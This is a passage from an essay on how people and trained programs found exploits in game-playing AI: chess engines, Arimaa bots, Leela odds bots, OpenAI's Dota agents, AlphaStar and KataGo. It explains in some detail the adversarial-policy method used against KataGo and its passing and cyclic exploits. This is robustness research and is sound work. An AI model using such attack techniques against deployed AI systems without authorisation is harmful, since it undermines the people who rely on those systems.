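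A stronger engine makes fewer mistakes to build on, but the player can still improve by one move per game. An opening book doesn't help if the program always picks the same line from it. *Tricks to improve bot performance* describes another bot whose "best" book line contained a threefold repetition, which is a draw, so every game against an opponent who never varied ended in that draw. The operator fixed this by letting the bot sometimes ignore the book, with a chance that increased over consecutive book moves.

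### What Hyatt changed in Crafty

Hyatt made Crafty's openings less predictable in the mid-1990s. Against grandmasters, version 9.22 chose each book move in proportion to how often grandmasters had played it, and against other people it used the square roots of those counts. If grandmasters had played one move 900 times and another 100 times, the second move would have a 10 percent chance against a grandmaster. Against anyone else, the square roots, 30 and 10, would raise that to 25 percent, so someone who had prepared for the main line would face a different move more often.

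From version 11.8, Crafty also learned from its results. It tracked its scores for the first ten moves after leaving the book. If they showed the opening had gone very well or very badly, it adjusted a value stored for each book move it had played. The last book move got the full adjustment, and earlier ones got less.

At first this made Crafty predictable in a new way. In version 11.10, once one move had a positive value, the program would keep playing it until enough losses brought the value below zero. Hyatt noticed this, and version 11.11 shifted all the values so that the worst became 1, then squared them. Values of −2, 0 and 3 would become 1, 3 and 6, and then 1, 9 and 36. If the program chooses in proportion to these numbers, it plays the good move 78 percent of the time, the untried one 20 percent and the bad one 2 percent.

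None of this affects a player who closes the position in any opening, so Hyatt also changed the scoring. Version 9.25 added a larger penalty for blocked pawns on Crafty's own side of the board, to keep it out of cramped positions. Crafty would also give up a piece for a rook in the corner even though its knight could never get out, so version 9.15 penalised a trapped knight. It also tended to give up material for advantages that soon faded, and version 9.22 halved nearly all its positional scores to discourage this. Three versions later Hyatt had to raise the scores for advanced pawns again, because Crafty seemed to undervalue them after the halving.

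Recognising a fully blocked draw was harder. Crafty 20.0 included code for it. In *Draw detection code for closed positions in Crafty 20.0*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, tpetzke and Kempelen discussed a version that would switch such a check on or off at the start of each search. tpetzke objected that the program would then give the same position different scores at different times, which could corrupt its stored results. Kempelen thought the method's success would depend on how well the program could predict when the check was needed, and guessed that blocked positions didn't arise in 99 percent of searches. A check for such a rare case must add almost no computing time to the other searches.

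Hyatt valued the public games because they revealed faults. Notes on one of his talks, UMBC's *Crafty and Recent Developments in Computer Chess*, list feedback from thousands of ICC games among the reasons for Crafty's success. Hyatt had found that changes that worked on sets of chess problems did not always work against ICC players, and he advised against testing a program by playing it against itself.

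### Arimaa

The computer engineer Omar Syed invented Arimaa in 2002, prompted by Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue. He wanted a game that people could play with a chess set and enjoy, but that would be hard for computers. Each player has, from strongest to weakest, an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits, and wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. A turn consists of up to four single-square steps, and a stronger piece can push or pull a weaker one.

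Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* reports that a player, with four steps to combine, has about 17,000 possible moves per turn, compared with about 30 in chess. One move by each side gives roughly 290 million possibilities, compared with about 900 in chess. The board changes slowly, so people can plan ahead without looking at most of the moves. Captures are also fairly hard to force, and a search finds nothing definite during long stretches of a game.

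Anyone could play the bots on the Arimaa website. By the usual account, regulars learned set ways of beating particular bots and repeated them for rating points, which they called bot-bashing. The Elo system has no defence against this. After each game it changes a player's rating by

K × (S − E)

where S is the result, E is the expected score from the rating difference, and K is a constant, say 20. Someone rated 400 points below a bot has an expected score of 0.09, so each win is worth about 18 points. After passing the bot by 400 points, the same player still gains nearly 2 points for every win. The rating of such a player says little about how they would do against anyone else, and the bot's rating falls below its real strength against people who don't know the trick.

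Syed also offered a prize of at least $10,000 for a program that ran on an ordinary computer and could beat three chosen human players, with at least three games against each. The human team won every year from 2004 to 2014. The yearly scores on Arimaa's official page add up to 82 human wins and 15 losses, and no program won more than three games in a match. In the later years, the leading programs played a screening round against other people before each prize match, which gave outsiders a chance to find faults first.

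In 2015 David Wu's program Sharp won 28 of its 30 screening games and then beat the three defenders 7–2. Wu, who later wrote KataGo, used the older design of tree search and a hand-written formula, and added special rules for known weak spots, including the elephant blockade. An elephant can push a weaker piece only into an empty square, so an opponent can shut it in by lining up pieces one behind another. Sharp examined a few extra kinds of move in such positions.

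Wu had measured an improvement of 400 Elo points over the previous year by playing Sharp against its older versions, the kind of test Hyatt distrusted. This time the program also did better against people. Wu thought luck had probably helped, and claimed only that Sharp was at least close to the level of the top players. If the two sides were evenly matched, the program would score 7–2 or better about 9 percent of the time. Sharp's win ended the Challenge, so the best human players had no further prize match in which to look for its weaknesses.

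### Leela without a queen

No human now has a realistic chance of winning a normal game against a top chess engine. Since 2023, volunteers have offered people a more even game on Lichess, with bots that start without a piece. The bots run Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. An engine that expects perfect replies has no good way to choose between moves when they all lose. The project therefore began with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela assume that the opponent will make mistakes. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, and that these were much stronger.

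Nakamura has played three matches against the Leela odds bots. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the bots, gives the results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and has also reported several larger tests. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes an event for 19 players at a chess club, where the organisers could rule out cheating. Most of the players had an extra rook and at least 90 minutes each. In *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games, with the bot giving up its queen for a knight.

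| Human side | Bot's handicap | Speed | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | Drawn match |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 2–14 |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 4½–9½ |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Rook | Blitz | 14½–44½ |
| Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | Rook | Classical | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | Blitz | 20–14 |

Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, was the only player to win the prize. Strong players scored so badly in the first 300 games that Kaufman added a second per move, and they then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. More time helps human players a great deal. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes a match against Leela that Benjamin, a grandmaster, won at knight odds with classical time limits.

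Closed positions now tend to favour the engine. Kaufman reports that Leela often played for them in the prize games, because the human player could not see how to win without giving material back. A player with an extra queen has to make progress, as Rybka had to in 2008, and blitz leaves little time to find a breakthrough. Nakamura said during his knight-odds match that he wanted to avoid closed positions but couldn't.

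### Wins with extra material

Most human wins against these bots are not exploits. A player who starts with an extra rook should win, so beating the bot may only mean that the player kept the advantage. The five players who won in the Jerusalem event did so by playing very well. Nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent, on Lichess's measure of how closely a player's moves match Stockfish's standard, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

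The formal definition of exploitability doesn't help here, because it compares the opponent's best result with the result of perfect play. If perfect play already wins for the human, no opponent can do better, so a bot that starts from a lost position has an exploitability of zero however badly it plays. It is more useful to check whether the human relied on a habit of this particular bot, and whether a weaker player could copy the method.

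By that standard, some of the published lines look like exploits. In November 2024 the programmer Uri Blass wrote on TalkChess that it was too easy to prepare against the queen-odds bot. The exchange, *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (Blass and Kaufman, 2024), covers a game whose first seven moves Blass already knew from earlier games, because the bot seemed to repeat itself from the fourth move on. About an hour later Kaufman promised to change the opening book and perhaps the settings and the network. One option was a higher "temperature", which makes the bot choose more randomly among its moves.

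A Lichess user called ArnieChipmunk, who holds the Candidate Master title, relied on the same habit at knight odds. *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black* describes almost 1,000 games, in which ArnieChipmunk scored barely 1 percent overall. Playing White, ArnieChipmunk noticed that the bot often castled early and then let the h-pawn advance quickly against its king. ArnieChipmunk resigned other games as early as the second or third move to get that position again, and won after about 150 attempts.

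As Black, ArnieChipmunk, who had written a book on an old opening called the Center Game, aimed for an endgame from that opening. Black returned the extra knight for a pawn and still stood better. ArnieChipmunk lost the first few of these endgames but learned from each loss where to improve. The bot kept following the same plan, which was not the best defence according to Stockfish, and eventually Black won. A few weeks later ArnieChipmunk published another winning line in *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*. The line was based on an eighteenth-century opening with a very bad reputation, and the bot had followed it into a rook sacrifice that Morphy worked out in the 1850s.

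The predictable replies made this possible, but ArnieChipmunk still had to win difficult endgames against a superhuman engine. Even someone who copied the moves would need to be a strong player to win. Blass's seven moves have a similar limit, because they sometimes won at once but otherwise only increased an already large advantage.

Draws were easier to reproduce. Leela plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50 percent at the given odds, so when it is well behind it often accepts a draw by repetition. In Jerusalem, weaker players took these draws and stronger ones played on, which is one reason the bot's results looked better against stronger players.

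Another way to draw was to block the whole position. A TalkChess member called Father, who has for years promoted what he calls "Antichess", posted a one-minute game against the queen-for-knight bot. Black let the bot win a rook for a knight, locked the pawns, and moved only the king from move 30. Leela made two more pawn moves, both harmless, and the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule on move 134. The game resembles Nakamura's, except that Leela was behind in material and had no reason to avoid a draw.

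Father had reached the top of a leaderboard for games against the queen-odds bot. Black starts these games with a winning advantage, so a draw is a failure by the standards of chess, but the leaderboard treated both sides as equals, which made draws a repeatable way to gain points. The organisers then halved the weight of draws, and Father complained that they had written the rule to remove him. Blass also thought the change unfair and proposed keeping two lists, but Kaufman replied that it would hardly affect the top places.

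The developers have also changed the bots to avoid draws more often. In November 2024 they gave the rook-odds bot a network trained for that handicap, and Kaufman expected far fewer draws as a result. A year later they changed the search to examine more positions once the bot was no longer losing. Better play makes the bots harder for everyone to beat, including someone with a prepared trick, so we can't tell from a fall in human wins whether a particular weakness is gone.

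### Attempts that nobody counted

Lichess keeps records of games, whereas spectators on the ICC had to rely on memory, so we now know much more about failed attempts to beat engines. *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (Blass and Giorgio, 2024) mentions one player who had lost 216 games to the knight-odds bot, drawn 4 and won 1. Anyone who saw only the win could think the bot was much easier to beat.

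But complete records still don't show how hard people were trying. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler found that over one month the bot playing without its queenside knight scored 1,034½ points from 1,123 games, or 92 percent. If players like ArnieChipmunk resigned on move 2 to wait for a better opening, those games count as wins for the bot. Another player told Blass that he had lost most of his games because he was tired, playing for fun, and using a friend's faulty mouse. Some players may also have secretly used an engine, which would make the bot look weaker than it is.

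A prize gives people a reason to try and lets the organiser set conditions, but the best score among many entrants may still be partly luck. Thirteen players made serious attempts at the slower speed in Kaufman's challenge, and Xiong did best. Leaving draws aside, a player exactly as good as the bot at those odds would score at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five. Xiong's score alone therefore doesn't show that he is stronger than the bot at this handicap, though he may well be, since he was also one of the highest-rated players to enter.

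It is even harder to conclude anything when nobody finds a weakness. Sharp played 30 screening games in 2015 and lost two. ArnieChipmunk needed five times as many games to get a first win at knight odds with White. The people who chose to play Sharp may have wanted a good game or a look at the new champion, so we can't infer from these results what a determined opponent would have found in another hundred games.

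## Public trials of Dota and StarCraft agents

People who tried to beat chess engines on public servers mostly worked alone, and few of them counted their failures. For four days in April 2019, by contrast, the AI company OpenAI let anyone play against its agent for the video game Dota 2, invited them to look for exploits, and recorded the results. It had run a smaller trial in 2017, when visitors to a tournament found several ways to beat a simpler Dota bot. DeepMind also tested an agent on the public in 2019, in the game StarCraft II, but hid the agent's identity, so opponents had little chance to study it.

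Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, in which each player controls one hero. Heroes earn gold and experience, buy items and fight, while computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes defended by towers. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base, and a game usually lasts about 45 minutes. In StarCraft II, two players each gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the other's buildings. In both games, everyone acts at once and players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so one loss is weak evidence of a fault, as in Fog of War chess.

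### The one-on-one bot

OpenAI's first Dota bot played a one-on-one version of the game, in which both sides use the same hero. Under the usual rules, a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. The bot learned mainly by self-play, and OpenAI showed it in August 2017 at The International, Dota's annual championship.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives the results day by day. On Monday the bot beat three strong players, losing one game to the professional Pajkatt. All three thought Sumail, the top one-on-one player, would work out how to beat it. On Wednesday it beat Arteezy, another leading professional, 10–0, and he said the same about Sumail. On Thursday Sumail lost 6–0 to a newer version and called it unbeatable. He then played Wednesday's version and seems to have won two games out of three. The bot's ten straight wins against Arteezy therefore did not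 show how it would do against another top player.

Pajkatt had won his game with an unusual purchase, an early magic wand. The wand stores a charge when a nearby enemy casts a spell, and its owner can use the charges to regain health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself with it. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had trained only against a few dozen approved sets of items, and none of them included an early wand.

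OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the approved list that week and kept training. By Thursday the bot had learned to cast spells from where its opponent couldn't see it, which stops the opponent's wand from gaining charges. The developers hadn't known about this rule until Sumail pointed out what the bot was doing. We don't know that the added items caused the habit, but a bot that never faced an early wand would have had less reason to learn it.

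### A thousand games at the tournament

OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament play the bot. The visitors played more than 1,000 games, trying to win by any means they could think of, and found three kinds of exploit that worked.

Some players led the bot's creeps away by meeting them as they appeared, well behind the front line, and getting them to give chase. After several waves, dozens of creeps would be following a player around the map instead of holding off the player's own creeps, which slowly wore down the bot's tower.

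Other players bought two cheap items, an Orb of Venom and a Wind Lace. The orb slows enemies its owner hits, and the lace makes its owner faster. The bot could not escape a player who had both at the start of the game, so the player got a quick first kill and a head start on the second.

The remaining method was to hit the bot with three to five "razes" in quick succession while it was at level 1. A raze is a spell that damages a spot at a fixed distance, so this takes very good aim. Several players with ratings between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. At the time, 58 percent of Dota players had ratings below 3,000 and 99.99 percent below 7,500.

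Leading the creeps away and buying the two items clearly count as exploits, since they let weaker players beat a bot that had defeated professionals. The razes are less clearly an exploit, because they depended so much on skill. A Dota personality called SirActionSlacks tried another trick, rushing the bot with couriers (the units that deliver items) to distract it, but this failed.

According to Dot Esports, non-professionals had claimed all 50 prizes for beating the bot by the end of one day. If those wins were among the 1,000 or so games, visitors won about 5 percent of them, or more if anyone won after the prizes ran out. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who blogged about the matches, notes that the visitors played against an older version of the bot, not the best one. The version that Sumail called unbeatable may have been harder to exploit, but he played it only six times, and nobody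 made a thousand attempts to beat it.

### From one player to five

OpenAI thought it could fix each of these faults as it had fixed the agent's weakness to the early wand, but it didn't expect this approach to work for the full game, where players can create too many odd situations to list. It therefore trained OpenAI Five, its agent for five-a-side games, on deliberately varied situations.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the variation in Five's training games. Heroes started with random changes to their speed, armour and other attributes. Training also randomized each team's heroes and added, removed or swapped some of the items they would buy. Five played 80 percent of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions, so that it would not lose the ability to beat them. Over ten months it played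 the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a team of very strong players, four of them current or former professionals, then lost a third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. OpenAI (2018) reported that Five's own estimate of its chance of winning the third game was 2.9 percent before play began. Giving Five bad heroes was an easy way to beat it, but opponents could not do this in a normal game, where the two teams take turns picking heroes and Five picked its own.

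Five lost twice to professionals later that month. After much more training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Irpan notes that one ranking placed OG only eleventh by then, though Five had also beaten three other professional teams in private. After the match, OG's N0tail said that his team would surely win one game out of five, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty. Irpan expected the public to find a simple trick that beat Five once they could play it, because so many people would be trying.

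### The Arena count

OpenAI opened Five to the public the following Thursday evening and closed it at midnight on Sunday, about 78 hours later. OpenAI (2019) called this trial the Arena and said it would help answer how exploitable Five was. Players faced a frozen version of Five, and an OpenAI team member, nadipity, relayed a colleague's explanation on Reddit that it learned nothing from Arena games. Players could therefore reuse whatever worked, and they compared notes on Reddit and Discord.

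Berner and colleagues count 7,257 competitive games by 3,193 teams. Five won 4,075 of them outright, and its opponents abandoned another 3,140. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. (Some reports give a total of 42,729 games, but most of those were cooperative, with people and bots on the same side.)

The loss rate depends on what we do with the abandoned games:

- If they count as wins for Five, it lost 42 of 7,257 games, or 0.58 percent.
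- If we leave them out, it lost 42 of 4,117, or 1.02 percent.

The lower figure counts every abandoned game as a win for Five. That is mostly reasonable, because people often gave up when they were losing, but some left straight after the heroes were chosen and a few had technical problems. The higher figure is right only if people would have won abandoned games as often as the games they finished, which overestimates their chances. The true rate is probably between the two, and closer to 0.58 percent.

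OpenAI Five first lost in game 459, after six hours and nine minutes, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, so a shorter trial might have recorded no losses. Two other reports allow a rough check on whether people improved. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that three teams had won after 1,000 games. Partway through the trial, Sputnik's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) gave Five's record as 1,923 wins and 9 losses, each to a different team.

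| Part of the Arena | Games | Losses by Five | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 games | 1,000 | 3 | 0.30% |
| Up to the Sputnik report | 932 | 6 | 0.64% |
| The rest | 5,325 | 33 | 0.62% |

Five lost less often at the start, but even with a constant loss rate it would lose three or fewer of its first 1,000 games about 17 percent of the time. One team won ten games in a row, nearly all of them in the last part of the trial. Without that team, Five's loss rate in the last part falls to about 0.4 percent. That team clearly learned to beat Five, but there is little sign that people in general did. New teams may have kept arriving and losing their first games, which would hide any improvement among those who stayed.

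### What a team with a method could expect

Neither 0.58 nor 1.02 percent tells us how often a team would win if it knew a good method. Suppose that such teams played a share f of the games and won a proportion q of them, while everyone else won a proportion b. Then

overall loss rate for Five = f · q + (1 − f) · b

The Arena measured only the overall rate. Even if nobody won without a method, so that b is zero, the 42 losses could have come from 47 games with a method that works 90 percent of the time or from 467 games with one that works 9 percent of the time. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release Five, because f can rise quickly once players share a method.

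More usefully, GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games. They must have played about 175 games between them. As an estimate of how often their methods worked, 24 percent is too low because it includes games they lost before finding a method, and too high because it leaves out teams that used the same method and never won.

The best evidence is the run of ten wins. A team with a 0.58 percent chance of winning each game would win ten in a row about once in 10^22 tries. With a 24 percent chance, it would do so about once in 1.6 million tries, and with a 75 percent chance, about once in eighteen. The team's real chance was therefore probably high, though this was the best run among thousands of teams, so luck may explain part of it. Those ten games add only 0.14 percentage points to Five's overall loss rate.

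The remaining 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits three other teams with three wins in a row, but at most two of the 28 could have won three times.

### Split-pushing

According to ONE Esports, the team that won ten in a row used split-pushing. Its players attacked buildings along one lane, avoided fights with Five's heroes, and killed Five's creeps before they could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so Five could not simply attack the base while the human players were elsewhere. The players escaped using invisibility, which Five handled badly. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once they had a path to the Ancient, they destroyed it before Five reacted.

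Like Levy against chess programs, the players avoided the kind of contest the machine was best at. Five relied heavily on large group fights and coordinated them very well. In self-play its opponents were just as good at group fights, so training did less to teach it how to play against a team that refused to fight. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, gave the same advice during the trial, saying that teams won by using every weakness they could find, slowly building up resources, and never giving Five a fair fight.

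Some of the weaknesses came from parts of Five that did not learn. Hand-written rules decided what it bought, which items it kept ready and how it used its courier. Under these rules, Five kept buying wards, which reveal part of the map, and it sometimes dropped four of them in the same place. The team guessed it was making room for more valuable items.

Other weaknesses came from missing information. A contributor to the Reddit discussion explained that Five couldn't see the area covered by Shrapnel, a spell that damages anyone standing in it, so its heroes walked in and left only after getting hurt. An OpenAI team member agreed that the developers had missed some observations. More self-play would not have supplied the missing information, just as a faster search would not have helped Selene. But Brockman thought Five could learn to deal with invisibility through training.

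### Whether the exploits were easy

After the Arena, Brockman concluded that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". He said this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust.

GamesBeat reports that 115 people beat Five in competitive games, with an average rating of 6,500, and that 63 percent of them held the game's top rank. The visitors in 2017 had won with two cheap items or a trail of creeps, but nothing that simple seems to have worked against Five. Beating Five by split-pushing required all five players on a team to coordinate for most of a game and to escape when Five came after them.

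During the trial, Brockman asked whether top teams could learn to beat Five consistently and whether exploits would let even low-ranked teams win. One team learned to beat it consistently. No low-ranked team found a reliable method in the Arena's four days, though one may still exist.

The Arena was open for only four days, which gave teams little time to practise when a game lasts 45 minutes. The average team played 2.3 competitive games. N0tail thought OG would need about fifty to win reliably. That many full-length games would take more than 37 hours, and the most active participant spent just under 30 hours in the Arena. The team with ten wins also found its method late, so other teams had little time to copy it. If the Arena had stayed open for another month, we would know whether weaker teams could learn to split-push too.

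The trial also covered only part of Dota. Five could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed several items that let a player control extra units. Seventeen heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five, while the full set makes about 168 million, so the Arena covered roughly 0.004 percent of possible teams. That percentage exaggerates the gap, because many teams play alike. But some of the missing heroes have abilities that Five had never faced, and a player looking for exploits would start with them. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but Five did not learn to play the new ones at a professional level in time for the match against OG.

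In May and June 2019, OpenAI then trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its software. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against Five. If a win scores 1 and an even contest is worth 0.5, Five's exploitability was at least 0.48 out of a maximum of 0.5, so it was far from perfect play. Rerun was probably just a stronger player, so this doesn't reveal an exploit that people could use. But it does mean that Five's record against the public was much better than its worst case.

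### AlphaStar and its exploiters

DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in private matches in December 2018. DeepMind (2019) explains in a January post, *AlphaStar*, that it trained a league of agents against one another, then picked agents for the matches from the mixture that was hardest to exploit. It didn't use the same agent twice, so if MaNa noticed a weakness in one game, his next opponent might not have it.

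MaNa won another game, played live, in January 2019. His opponent was a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, while the earlier agents could see all visible units at once. It had trained for only seven days, but DeepMind internally rated the camera version almost level with an agent that had the full view. By the usual account, MaNa kept flying a small force to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar kept bringing its whole army home to respond, which gave him time to build a stronger army. If so, he found a repeatable mistake during a single game. But he had no rematch against the same prototype, so we can't tell how reliably the tactic would have worked.

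DeepMind then made the search for weaknesses a larger part of training. Agents trained by simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies, and playing against a mixture of past versions had not produced strong enough agents. An October post, also called *AlphaStar* (DeepMind, 2019), describes training two types of agent with different goals instead. Main agents tried to beat every opponent, while exploiter agents tried only to expose the main agents' flaws, even if their own strategies would lose to most other opponents. Whenever an exploiter found a strategy that worked, the main agents had to play against it and learn to counter it.

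An exploiter automatically found weaknesses like the one Pajkatt had exploited in the one-on-one bot with an early wand, and it could do so many times without waiting for a professional player. OpenAI Five had no such opponents, since its current and past selves were all trying to play well in general. But an exploiter finds only what its own training leads it to try. DeepMind based the agents' early play on human games and kept steering them towards human strategies, because otherwise they would hardly ever have found a good plan among so many possible actions. Both the exploiters and the main agents could therefore miss a sufficiently strange strategy.

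### A ranking earned in disguise

DeepMind tested the new AlphaStar on StarCraft II's European servers from July 2019. Players could agree to face it, but DeepMind did not tell them when they were playing against it. In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, David Silver, who co-led the project, compared this to a blind experiment. He wanted to know how well AlphaStar did against the ordinary pool of players.

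After 50 games, some players saw through the disguise. They noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and the replays showed actions that looked almost impossible for a person. Vice reports that DeepMind withdrew that version. DeepMind spread the final version over several accounts and switched between them regularly.

AlphaStar's final version won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players and placed above 99.8 percent of active players. We can't compare that figure with Five's 99.4 percent, which is a share of games, not players. AlphaStar was not superhuman. Rock Paper Shotgun notes that it could not beat the very best players, so many of its 29 losses may have been to people who played better.

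Hiding AlphaStar's identity was a sensible way to measure its general strength. If people had known what they were facing, some would have tried strange strategies they would never use against a person, and the ranking would have measured something different. But the anonymity also kept people from looking for exploits. An opponent who beat AlphaStar usually didn't know they had played it, couldn't ask for a rematch and had no reason to tell anyone how the game went.

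We therefore can't tell how well the exploiter agents exposed AlphaStar's weaknesses. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before, and MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. DeepMind published the replays, so other players could look for weaknesses too, but they couldn't test their ideas against the agent because DeepMind didn't release it.

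## Machine search for exploits in Go

Unlike AlphaStar, KataGo is open to everyone. Its developer, David Wu, publishes the program and the networks from every stage of its training. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used them to train a program solely to beat KataGo.

Machine search found two exploits in KataGo. The passing exploit gets KataGo to end the game too early, but works only when KataGo searches very little. The cyclic exploit captures a large ring of KataGo's stones, and works even when KataGo plays far above the level of the best human players.

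### Liberties, capture and living groups

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group, so one move can remove dozens of stones from the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. Most living groups enclose two separate empty spaces, called eyes. To capture such a group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually survives. A group that can't survive is called dead, and players normally leave it on the board because neither side gains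 by spending moves on it.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring rules in these experiments, each side gets a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty intersection that only its stones surround. White gets another 6.5 points for moving second.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

The researchers kept KataGo's network fixed, so it could not learn from its defeats. They could get the network's move probabilities for any position, but they did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access.

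The attacking program learned in much the same way as KataGo, but it played against KataGo instead of itself. In self-play, the moves of both sides become training data. The researchers used only the positions where the attacker was to move, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker also used a different tree search. A program that trains by self-play can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, since the opponent is a copy. The attacker's search instead sampled KataGo's replies from the probabilities in KataGo's own policy output. This let it find moves that are good only against KataGo. Suppose a trap loses to one reply and wins against all others. A minimax search would score it as a loss. If KataGo's network gives the correct reply a probability of 2 percent, the attacker's search would give the trap a 98 percent chance of winning.

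These predictions describe KataGo playing without search, so they underestimate its strength when it does search. The researchers also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree. This predicts its replies much better, but against KataGo at 4,096 visits the attacker's search needs about 4,096 times as much computation, so they used it only in smaller tests.

The attacker started from a network with random weights, partly so that it would try strange strategies rather than just become another good Go player. But a random player loses every game to KataGo and learns little from losing repeatedly. To make the losses more useful, the attacker's network also learned to predict which side would own each point at the end of the game, as KataGo's does.

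The researchers also started the attacker against easier opponents. The training that produced the cyclic exploit had 28 stages. The attacker first faced an early KataGo network without search and moved on once it won more than half its games. After ten more networks, each stronger than the last, it faced the strongest one with 2 visits of search, and the number of visits then doubled at each stage up to 131,072. In these later stages it had to win 75 percent of its games before moving on.

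### The passing exploit

Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker against the strongest KataGo network with its search turned off. Without search, this network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took 20.4 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre chip. Training the KataGo network took at least 15,881 such days, so the attacker used at most 0.13 percent as much compute.

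The attacker secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, then places a few stones inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo is far ahead by ordinary standards, so it also passes, which ends the game. But the computer scoring rules leave the attacker's stray stones on the board unless KataGo has made their capture certain. The empty points around those stones touch both colours and so count for neither side, while the attacker's corner counts in full.

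In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in 247 and lost all of those. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5 percent, and its predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points. One more pass by its opponent would end the game with KataGo losing by 86 points.

Many Go players objected that this was not a real defeat, because two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, reply that KataGo lost under the rules used most often in its training. The researchers had also switched off the settings that make KataGo pass as a courtesy to human opponents. Wang conceded in an online discussion that the attacker won on a technicality, but said that KataGo's training had covered it.

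KataGo failed at the task its developer had set it, which answers the claim that the test was unfair. But the exploit would not help anyone win an ordinary game, and a little search removes it. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the attacker's win rate dropped to 15 percent, or to 88 percent if the attacker modelled KataGo's search exactly. At 32 visits, the attacker could no longer win.

Finding this weakness hardly required a trained attacker. A simple script that placed random stones near the edge won 45 percent of its games against the same network when KataGo played Black without search. An older network lost every game to a script that played at random anywhere on the board. Premature passing probably caused these losses too, because the older network no longer lost to either script once the researchers restricted its passes.

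A hand-written patch let KataGo pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay inside its own secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,600 games against the patched version. That version was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a standoff called a seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo often couldn't pass, and another attacker learned to set up such positions. This attacker lost to the original KataGo, so the weakness it exploited came from the patch.

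### The cyclic exploit

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo. They also tested this attacker against the original KataGo to check that it was not just exploiting the patch.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
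| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last row is less precise than the others, because 36 wins in 50 games is consistent with a true win rate of about 58 to 84 percent. The attacker used only 600 visits in all these games, and giving it more did not help.

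The team's Go expert analyzed one of the attacker's wins. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began to build a small group that looked dead, and KataGo's stones closed around it. Starting at move 74, the attacker took more than 100 moves to surround those stones from the outside as they joined into a ring. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

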